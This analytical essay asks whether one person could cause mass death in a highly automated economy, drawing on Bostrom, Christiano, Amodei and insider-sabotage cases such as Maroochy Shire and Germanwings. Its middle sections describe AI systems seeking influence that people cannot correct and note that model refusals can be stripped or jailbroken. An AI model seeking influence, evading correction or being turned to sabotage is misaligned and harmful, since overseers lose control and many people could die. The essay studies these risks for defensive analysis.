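# How one person could cause catastrophe in a highly automated economy

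## The claim and the conditions it depends on

In a highly automated economy, machines and AI systems do most of the work that supplies food, water, power, transport, care and software, and few people are trained to do that work instead. No country has such an economy yet. Researchers who study global catastrophic risks (events that could kill a large share of humanity) discuss what might go wrong in one, including the harm a single person could cause.

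The claim is that one person with no human accomplices might be able to kill as many people as once took an army, if automated labour and infrastructure run most of what people depend on to live, and if the machines share AI models, suppliers and update systems. The person could do this through sabotage, by deliberately disabling or misdirecting systems they can access, or through malicious release, by setting loose something that then acts or spreads by itself, such as a hostile AI system or self-spreading software.

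Automation could remove people who would refuse to take part in an attack and leave fewer people to repair the damage. Soldiers can refuse orders, and ten thousand lorry drivers will not all obey the same murderous one, but ten thousand driverless lorries running the same software might. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a society could become this dependent on automation. No government wants to give up the economic advantage, and automated farms and builders make life cheaper. By the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run power grids, water treatment, food distribution and manufacturing, and shutting them down would mean immediate collapse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar drift, in which firms need ever more AI to keep pace with operations that AI already manages, and people lose the skills to take back command. It separately lists an individual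 deliberately unleashing a powerful system as another way of losing control of AI. The single-actor claim combines the two, with one person triggering a catastrophe in a society that dependence on automation has made vulnerable. Both papers present these as scenarios, and neither measures how likely they are.

### Six conditions

For the claim to come true, six things have to happen:

1. Someone wants to cause mass harm.
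2. That person gains access to a system that matters.
3. One change reaches many systems.
4. Essential services stop or turn harmful.
5. People do not notice in time to halt the change.
6. People cannot restore the services before stocks of water, food, fuel and medicine run out.

A catastrophe requires every condition to hold. Without a motive there may be accidents but no attack, and a person with a motive but no access can't carry one out. If the change reaches only one plant or region, the neighbours can send help. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) notes that a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe. In its scheme, a global catastrophe requires a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate both. If the change reaches many machines but water and power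 keep flowing, the owners face a large repair bill. Early notice lets people halt the change before it causes damage, and a quick enough repair limits the harm to an outage.

The last two conditions are a matter of timing. Let D be the time people need, once services begin to fail, to find the cause and stop it. Let R be the recovery time, the time needed to restore services to a level that keeps their users alive, and let S be the time that stocks last. Mass death from deprivation then requires

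D + R > S.

A town with three days of water in its towers survives a fault that takes engineers one day to find and another to repair. If the repair takes a week, the town needs water from outside, and whether anyone can send it depends on how many other towns have the same fault. The claim therefore depends heavily on how many places a single change affects, because a more widespread fault takes longer to repair and leaves fewer places able to help.

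When a service turns harmful and its machines injure people directly, full shops don't delay the damage. The obvious response is to switch the machines off, but if they also deliver the food, stocks then start to run down.

The probability that one attempt meets all six conditions is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆, where p₁ is the probability that someone has the motive, p₂ is the probability that such a person gains access, and so on, each conditional on all the steps before it. As an illustration, if every factor were one half, the product would be 1 in 64; if every factor were nine tenths, it would be a little over one half. Requiring many conditions lowers the probability, but the factors need not be independent, so one decision can raise several of them. For example, a utility that lets its experienced operators go becomes less likely both to notice an attack and to recover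 from one.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on how AI could contribute to extinction or collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step in any causal chain of this kind needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole pathway. They also caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk on that pathway but may leave other routes open.

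From the third condition onwards, it matters little whether the person intended harm. An engineer who sends out a faulty update by mistake may set off the same sequence as a saboteur, so accidents are useful evidence about how far a failure spreads and how fast people recover. They are poor evidence about motive, and attacks are probably harder to detect than accidents, since a careless engineer does not try to hide the fault.

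### Four outcomes

The chain, if complete, ends in mass death but not extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg distinguish three layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from reaching global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. All six conditions concern prevention and response. An argument that extinction would follow must also show that resilience fails, which requires distinguishing four outcomes.

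The mildest is a costly outage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) models a severe one, in which AI systems destabilise energy grids and 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand goes unmet across the EU and the United States for three months. That comes to between 82 and 246 terawatt-hours. At the paper's range of $10,000 to $15,000 of lost value per megawatt-hour, the damage would be between about $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. This excludes deaths, of which there would surely be some. Even so, 85 per cent or more of the electricity would still flow, so most of the means of recovery would still be available.

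There is no agreed number of deaths that makes an event a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example, while *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* uses the loss of at least 10 per cent of the global population, which today would be more than 800 million people. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "civilizational devastation" means harm as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. The lowest and highest of these death tolls differ by a factor of several hundred, so the claim that one person could cause "catastrophe" depends on which threshold the speaker means.

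Collapse without recovery means that humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. Heavy damage alone does not establish this because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if one of them spares the knowledge, coordination and means of reconstruction. Recovery would not have to restore today's institutions. Sabotage seems less likely to prevent recovery than, say, a nuclear war, because an attack that stops machines leaves most of the machines, the farmland and the written knowledge in place. The survivors would still have to be numerous and organized enough to use them.

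Extinction is the hardest outcome to reach. People live all over the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Some, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, go months without outside contact, and some have several years of food stored. A failure of automated services would kill the people who depend on them, so extinction would require a further mechanism to kill everyone else.

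### Takeovers and seizures of power

The single-actor claim resembles a better-known worry, an AI takeover that no human intended, but rests on different premises. In such a takeover, AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not give them, and people lose the ability to correct or stop them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, therefore classes loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use. A saboteur doesn't need the systems to malfunction, because they may be following the saboteur's instructions perfectly.

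The other worry is that a group uses AI to seize power. Such a group has to keep the power stations running and the population alive, because it needs something to rule. A person who wants to cause mass death has no such constraint and doesn't need anyone's obedience once the damage is done. This makes the saboteur's task simpler, but it also removes the usual means of recruiting help.

Malicious release lies on the border between human misuse and takeover. It begins with a human decision, but if the released system can act for long without help and resist removal, what follows may look much like a takeover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would still call it a "malicious risk", their term for harm that a small group knowingly sets out to cause. But they count up to around a hundred thousand or a million people as "few". Much of what they call malicious risk would need a company, a military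 unit or a terrorist organisation, so it does not support a claim about one person.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gave a well-known account of how automation might carry society past a point of no return without any sudden leap in AI capability.

Christiano's argument starts with training, in which developers try out vast numbers of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence, so developers may keep some systems of this kind. While these systems are weak, they make themselves useful, and companies, governments and armies give them more and more work. Eventually, he wrote, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure",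 meaning a failure of many automated systems together. From then on, the systems have less reason to cooperate, since they may gain more by controlling what is left after a disaster.

He expected the breakdown to come at a time of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail under the local shock and enlarge the disturbance. Other systems would then face conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they would fail too. Frightened people would make the disruption worse. He found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines.

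Much of Christiano's scenario also applies to a human saboteur. Dependence on automated systems, the inability to recover and the spread of failure from one system to the next don't require misaligned AI, and Christiano names a cyberattack among the possible triggers. The account of how influence-seeking arises in training doesn't apply, because the human brings the hostile intent. The change in the machines' incentives once recovery has become impossible doesn't apply either. The aftermath is also different. Christiano's main distinction between his scenario and an ordinary breakdown is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them. After sabotage of otherwise obedient machines, the survivors face broken equipment but no opponent, unless the saboteur released a hostile AI.

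The failures are also correlated for a different reason. In Christiano's account, many different systems may fail together because they face the same incentives or the same unfamiliar conditions. A saboteur cannot rely on that and has to find something the systems share, such as a supplier, a model or an update channel (the route by which a supplier changes machines already in use).

Readers of the essay raised objections that bear on both versions. One argued that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. The same reader added that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, yet this does not make such a day likely. The first argument loses most of its force against a saboteur, because someone who wants mass death is not protecting a stake in the future,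 and a person acting alone does not need to coordinate with anyone. The analogy to coups still applies, because showing that society could not survive an event does not show that anyone could cause it. Another reader complained that the essay does not distinguish recoverable shocks from final ones, and asked whether AI would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure. The saboteur version has the same gap, and filling it would require estimates of recovery times and stocks for each service. In the discussion, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he did not present the scenario as the most likely future.

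### An earlier statement about malware and robots

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, from the late 2010s, addresses the attack more directly. It discusses computer viruses equipped with narrow AI, which is AI that performs well in one domain without general intelligence. Such a virus might adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. They argue that it would become a global risk if the hardware it affected were spread across the globe or could act globally. Their examples include driverless cars and home robots turned against people. They say an attack on billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots, the extreme case, may result in human extinction.

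They also anticipate the argument from dependence. Power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers. As computerisation goes on, they expect these industries to depend on computers completely, so that turning the computers off would leave people without food, heating and medication. They compare civilization to a multicellular organism, which a very small intervention can kill down to the last cell. The comparison is vivid but weak as evidence, because the cells of a body cannot live apart from it, whereas human settlements have often managed without one another.

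Turchin and Denkenberger's paper is an early statement of the danger from hostile software in a world of robots, but it barely discusses what one person could do and doesn't argue that a single actor would be enough. They treat the question of who might create such a virus as outside the paper's scope. They do remark that there has never been a shortage of virus writers, and suggest that a very sophisticated virus might come from a state, as with Stuxnet, which they cite as an instrument of cyber war. Elsewhere they name hackers, states and members of doomsday cults as possible culprits. They discuss AI-backed dictatorship under a separate heading.

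The paper's commentary is more restrained than its examples. It says that a virus affecting only one domain would not cause extinction, and that antivirus companies might be able to prepare if such viruses appeared gradually. People could also switch off the most vulnerable systems. The paper's main concern is a sudden breakthrough or a synchronised surprise attack. It does not reconcile the advice to switch systems off with its earlier warning that people without computers would go hungry. The two can both be true only at different levels of automation, because switching systems off is a remedy only while people can still do the work themselves.

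### Automation in late 2026

In late 2026 people can still do most of the work, and no economy meets the premise of the claim. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far. This finding rules out an economy in which machines have taken over most of the work. But overall employment is a blunt measure, since a country could lose most of its grid operators or water engineers without changing the national total much. For the infrastructure sectors, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that they expect human labour to be displaced gradually.

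The use of AI has spread fast. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In software, they report, AI agents could reliably do some jobs that take a human programmer about thirty minutes, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a figure from February is a poor guide to the end of the year. Turchin and Denkenberger cited a projection that most new cars would have some self-driving capability after 2030. That date is still ahead, and some self-driving capability falls far short of a fleet without drivers.

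Counts such as the share of code that AI writes, the share of firms that use AI and the number of robots at work can also mislead. They show how much machines are used in a job, but not whether people could do it without them. For the claim, a firm that automates a single step and loses the only employee who understood it is more worrying than one that lets AI write nearly all its software but keeps programmers who can read and repair every line.

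Automation is also uneven. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If AI systems failed today, large parts of the world would keep working much as before, except where they rely on food, fuel or medicine from the countries affected.

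## Whether one person would be enough

Even in a highly automated economy, someone would have to want to kill a very large number of people and be able to do it alone. Most writing about such people concerns weapons, and the fullest treatment, Bostrom's, starts from a hypothetical one.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

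In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb had required only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend, in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, he could hardly have kept the secret, because he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have left the excluded students wondering what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. In Bostrom's scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who merely want to see what happens sooner or later destroy many cities.

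Bostrom generalises from this. If technological development continues, according to the hypothesis, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a world order with three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose the act.
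- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the hypothesis to Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords, although Russell was speaking specifically about nuclear war.

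In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city. One person would not be enough, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be formidable. He contrasts this with a biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after release at a single point. One successful group would then be enough, and he expects that one would succeed within a few years. Fewer willing people are needed when a single act does more damage. Sabotage of a highly automated economy would resemble the biological case only if one change reached nearly every machine. If each change reached only the machines of one city, it would take hundreds of saboteurs to put the world in comparable danger.

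Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not respond to any deterrent. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He gives no data for this estimate.

### Hanson's doubts and Nielsen's analysis

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Some people in the technology world went further and argued that individuals and small groups were already becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

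Hanson also cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* and had plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

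Both remarks are brief and predate the AI systems now in use. But Sandberg's point about support teams matters to the single-actor claim, because the need for a team has kept the most destructive weapons out of individual hands. A reader of Hanson's post replied that a thief does not have to pay for the team. That is true only if the thief can use the stolen weapon without one. In a highly automated economy, machines might do the team's work.

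Hanson also worried that extreme cases make a bad basis for policy. For every unlikely catastrophe that seems to justify stronger government, there may be another that would justify weaker government, and weighing the two is very hard. This is an objection to Bostrom's remedies more than to his account of the danger.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen reads the hypothesis more sympathetically. He asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are almost impossible to govern. As a rival to Bostrom's view, he proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. Neither is testable in the usual sense. Inventing a cheap doomsday device would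 prove that one was possible but not that civilization had been bound to find it, and nobody can search through all possible technologies to rule one out.

Nielsen also warns against assuming that a weapon that is expensive today must always be expensive. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The cost of energy was therefore never the obstacle, and nobody could have known in advance how large the other obstacles would be.

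Nielsen came to think that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends not only on the laws of physics and the level of technology, but also on what the surroundings happen to be like. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it, and fire is far less dangerous in a town with fire engines and building regulations. A society could therefore become vulnerable through automation, without anyone discovering a new weapon. Hostile software that would be a nuisance in a society where people drive the lorries and turn the valves might be a recipe for ruin in one where nobody can do those jobs.

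### Accomplices who can refuse

Killing on a large scale has usually taken many people. Some make the weapons, others transport and guard them, and others give or carry out the orders. Any of them may refuse or warn somebody. Large organizations struggle to keep secrets even in wartime. Spies in the Manhattan Project, for example, helped the Soviet bomb effort.

Suppose that a plan needs m helpers and that each, independently, has a probability r of refusing or reporting it. The probability that all of them go along is

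(1 − r)ᵐ.

If each helper independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, ten helpers will all cooperate about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all cooperate only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A person who needs no helpers cannot be stopped by a helper's refusal.

The formula overstates the protection that human conscience provides, because recruiters pick people who are likely to agree, and in an army or a cult the obedience of some encourages the rest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo found enough willing members to release sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people, and governments have repeatedly found enough people to carry out genocide. The need for accomplices is a much greater obstacle for a private person with no office, money or followers.

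Forethought, a research organisation, argues in its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that leaders no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if they can replace them with AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued similarly in a January 2026 essay that autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. The argument also applies to mass murder, but a private saboteur would first have to gain command of the machines, which a head of state may already have.

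One person might not be enough, because developers can train AI workers to refuse harmful orders. Anthropic forbids its Claude models to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and runs a separate system that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. Trained refusal might be more dependable than human conscience. If a model reliably refuses to poison a reservoir, so will every copy of it, and nobody can bribe or frighten one copy into helping. An ordinary user would then have more trouble recruiting machines than people.

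The weakness of this reply is that the copies are identical. Anyone who can alter the model can remove every refusal at once, whereas someone who relies on human workers has to win them over one by one. Because the copies' refusals are not independent, the probability that they all cooperate is 1 − r, however many there are. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the refusal training withstands an attempt to remove it, a hundred copies would all cooperate one time in twenty, while a hundred human workers who were each 95 per cent likely to refuse would almost never all cooperate.

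Using several models would help only if their refusals failed independently. Amodei doubts that they would, since companies share training techniques and many systems may derive from a few base models. He also concedes that users can "jailbreak" any model, which means wording requests to get round its refusals without altering the model itself. Training is therefore a better defence against the general public than against the few people who can change the model.

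### Amodei on skill and restraint

Even a person who needs no accomplices may be too incompetent to do much harm. Amodei argues that AI could remove this protection too. Large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and he suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and patience. An AI system that guided an average person through a complex process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way, would give the loner an expert's ability.

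Biology is Amodei's main concern. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. These measurements are the developer's own and are now more than a year old.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who gain the ability to carry out a biological attack may not use it. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It may also require months of patience. Amodei thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers people's reluctance flimsy protection, because motives change and some ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of September 2001, invest a great deal of time and effort. He sees a serious risk of a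 major attack over a few years if millions of people have the ability.

It is unclear how far this applies to sabotage. Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, and that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. The second judgment holds while people can still work around their machines, but it would weaken as they grew more dependent on them. An attacker working remotely would also avoid the danger of infection. But an attack on shared infrastructure is at least as hard to aim as a disease, and it might cut off the attacker's own food and water.

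### What lone attackers have done

Amodei's examples of people with both skill and motive are Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. He argues that such people become famous because they are so unusual. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him acknowledging evidence that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". This weakens the supposed link between ability and restraint but does not disprove it, because making a pathogen or taking over a power grid takes far more skill than earning a university degree.

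The death tolls do not closely match the attackers' skill. Kaczynski killed three people and the anthrax letters killed five. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a home-made bomb and guns. The co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountain in 2015 killed 149 others, using only his ordinary access to the controls. Four notorious cases are too few for statistics, but in these, access to a place or machine full of people mattered more than scientific ability. If that holds more widely, Amodei's argument, which is about skill, may leave out much of the danger in an automated economy, because a person who already controls the machines does not need AI to teach them.

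Lone attackers have shown that the motive exists and that an occasional person has both motive and skill, but none has come close to killing several million people. That would be more than ten thousand times the death toll of the Germanwings crash.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how rare the motive would have to be for society to be safe. Suppose that N people hold access that could cause a catastrophe. Each has a yearly chance q of attempting it, and each attempt has a chance s of success. Any one person then succeeds in a given year with probability qs. If people act independently, the probability that nobody succeeds is (1 − qs)ᴺ, which for small qs is very close to exp(−Nqs). The yearly risk is therefore about

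1 − exp(−Nqs).

Suppose 100,000 people have access (N), each has a 0.00001 chance of making an attempt in a given year (q), and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of succeeding (s). Nearly all of these people are harmless, and on average one of them makes an attempt each year. The product Nqs is 0.1, which gives a 9.5 per cent risk of catastrophe a year. Over ten years the product is multiplied by ten and the risk reaches 63 per cent.

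*The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018, unfinished draft) uses essentially the same formula, with a single probability p in place of qs. In one of its examples, 100 groups each have a yearly chance of 0.00001 of causing a catastrophe. The accumulated risk reaches 10 per cent after about 100 years and 95 per cent after about 3,000.

Shovelain and Turchin then let the number of groups grow as technology gets cheaper. If the 100 groups doubled every two years, with p unchanged, the risk would pass 10 per cent after about ten and a half years and 95 per cent after about twenty. They therefore expect a "dangerous decade" in which the danger rises from negligible to overwhelming. Their conclusion depends on the number of people able to cause the harm growing exponentially, which is more plausible for harm done with cheap laboratory equipment than for harm done through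 the control rooms of a power grid.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

| N | q | s | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
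| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Nobody knows q to within a factor of ten. Bostrom's one in a million is a guess about the share of people who would cause destruction if they could, whereas q is a yearly rate among people with access, whom an employer may have screened. The difference matters for the ten-year figures, which assume a new chance of an attempt every year. If instead a fixed one in a million people are willing, a group of 100,000 with access would include 0.1 willing people on average. About nine times in ten, the group would include none, and waiting ten years would add no risk unless new staff joined or someone became willing.

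A record with no attempts would not rule out a substantial risk either. If 100,000 people held such access for ten years and nobody attempted anything, the usual statistical rule would give 95 per cent confidence that q was below about three in a million. If s is 0.1, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent a year.

The value of s is even less certain, because it combines the probabilities of the last four of the six conditions for a catastrophe, which cover everything that has to happen after the person gains access. If the four are equally likely, an s of 0.1 means each has a probability of about 0.56. If each probability were 0.1 instead, s would be 0.0001 and the yearly risk in the main example would drop from 9.5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

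Amodei's argument also fits the model. Multiplying an average q by an average s is correct only if the two are unrelated. If the people most inclined to attack are the least able, the true risk is lower. With N and q as in the main example, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent if everyone with a motive has a success rate of 0.001. If AI raises that rate to 0.1, the risk becomes 9.5 per cent, even though nobody's motives have changed.

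Reducing the number of people with the motive, for example by screening, would lower the risk much more when access to the technology is restricted. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. He has in mind technologies open to the whole world, where halving 8,000 willing people would still leave 4,000. If only 100,000 people have access, the expected number of willing people may be well below one, and halving it would roughly halve the risk. Bostrom makes a similar point about laboratories in the early years of a dangerous technology.

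### Fewer insiders

Automation also reduces N, which is the best reason to doubt that it makes a lone attack more likely. A water company that replaces most of its operators with software has fewer employees who could poison the supply. If the number of people with access falls from 100,000 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the yearly risk in the main example falls from 9.5 to 0.1 per cent. Employers can also vet and watch 1,000 people far more closely than 100,000, which should lower q as well.

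Dismissing the operators also removes colleagues who might have noticed an attack, so s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, may rise. At these values, though, the overall risk would still fall. Even if every attempt succeeded, the thousand remaining insiders would pose a risk of about 1 per cent a year, roughly a tenth of the original figure.

The comparison assumes that each of the 100,000 people could have caused a catastrophe. In today's economy most of them could damage only one plant or one district, so their s is close to zero for anything larger. Automation may replace them with a thousand people who can each reach every plant. Having fewer insiders makes a system safer if each one's reach stays the same, but automation tends to extend it.

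N also has to include outsiders who could obtain access by theft or deception. Suppose that ten million people could use AI to attempt a break-in, each with the same q of 0.00001 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if they tried. They would add about 1 per cent a year to the risk, as much as a thousand insiders whose attempts always succeeded. A company that halved its remaining staff would not reduce that part of the risk.

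## Insider sabotage, hidden changes to AI models, and release of a hostile AI

A person who wants to attack an important system first needs access to it. Employees and contractors may already have that access. An outsider might hide a harmful behaviour in an AI model that other people then install, or release software or an AI system that breaks in by itself. Insiders and people who wrote self-spreading software have done real damage. The evidence on hidden changes to models comes mostly from experiments, and the evidence on hostile AI systems comes from arguments and accidents.

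### Insiders

Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia, controlled its 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the control system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council refused him a job in January. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reports that he drove around the district at least 46 times between late February and 23 April 2000, using stolen equipment to send commands to the pumps. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

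Boden had never worked for the council, but he probably knew the system better than the council's technicians did, and after leaving his job he still had equipment and software that could control it. The council had no cyber security defences.

The council took weeks to realise that it was under attack. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first faults to late January. The council suspected the new control system, and the contractor reinstalled it, but the faults continued. The system kept no log, so the engineers had little idea what was happening until they installed a program to record the radio traffic. On 16 March they confirmed that a person was responsible, but they did not know who. The large spill came ten days later. By then the central computer could not control the pumps properly, and the workers who went out to run them by hand could not keep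 up.

Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment. Abrams and Weiss first describe the arrest as a lucky traffic stop, but in their account of the court case they say he was already under surveillance. It had taken nearly three months to find and stop him. The attacks ended with his arrest, but Idaho National Laboratory reports that faults did not return to their normal level until October, about six months later.

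Still, the damage was small. The spill was about 2 per cent of the sewage the district treated on an average day. The council spent 176,000 Australian dollars and the contractor more than 500,000. Taking three months to notice an attack would matter far more in a country's water supply, though an operator who logged every command would probably have noticed this one sooner.

Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, crashed his aircraft using the access his job gave him. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, by the French air accident investigators (BEA), describes how he waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. He did not respond when air traffic controllers called him or when people knocked. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors to keep intruders out, but the door also kept out everyone who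 might have saved the aircraft. BEA found that he had practised the settings on the previous flight, also while alone. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that all 150 people on board died.

Several doctors had known that Lubitz was ill. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of them told the airline or the authorities, and German rules did not say clearly when public safety outweighs medical confidentiality. Lubitz faced a loss of income and probably feared losing his licence, and he did not pass on all of his sick notes. BEA concluded that neither the airline nor the authorities could have kept him from flying that day, because nobody had informed them.

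This weakens the hope that a company with few insiders can simply vet them well. Screening depends partly on people reporting problems that could end their careers. In a highly automated economy, the few who still control important machines may have well-paid jobs that are hard to replace, which would give them even more reason to keep quiet.

Lubitz could crash only the aircraft he was flying. An airliner that flew itself would have no co-pilot, but somebody would control the software for the fleet. If that person could crash 500 aircraft, each with 150 people aboard, 75,000 people would die. To kill several million people directly, an attacker would need far more machines or far more lethal ones.

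Davis Lu, a software developer, began to sabotage his employer's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. He had worked since 2007 for the company, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies as Eaton, a power management firm. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and prevented people from logging in. He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company removed his name from its directory. When the company dismissed him on 9 September and disabled his account, the kill switch affected thousands of users around the world.

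Employers normally protect themselves against a hostile employee by cancelling that person's access, but cancelling Lu's access set off the attack. It caused hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses. The crime was poorly hidden, since Lu had put his initials in the name of the kill switch, but the court did not sentence him to prison until August 2025, almost six years after the attack. He received four years. Code that locks out staff would do more harm in a highly automated company, because the few people able to restore the machines would be among those locked out.

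Researchers at Michigan Technological University model the danger from insiders in a 2026 paper, *The Emerging Landscape of Cyberthreats in SCADA Deployment*. SCADA systems, like the one in Maroochy, let staff monitor and control pumps, valves and generators remotely. The researchers treat a system as moving between healthy, impaired and attacked states, and calculate how likely each state is over time under attacks by outsiders, attacks with an insider's help and coordinated attacks. They find that insiders cause more damage and are far more likely to succeed, because they have already passed many of the defences. An opinion column in The Blaze, *Now that everything is computer, it only takes one disgruntled employee* (2026), summarises the paper.

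Suppose a system has five barriers, each of which independently stops nine attempts in ten. An outsider gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts, while an insider who starts behind four of them succeeds once in ten. These figures depend entirely on the assumed probabilities. They can illustrate an insider's advantage, but not how often insiders attack.

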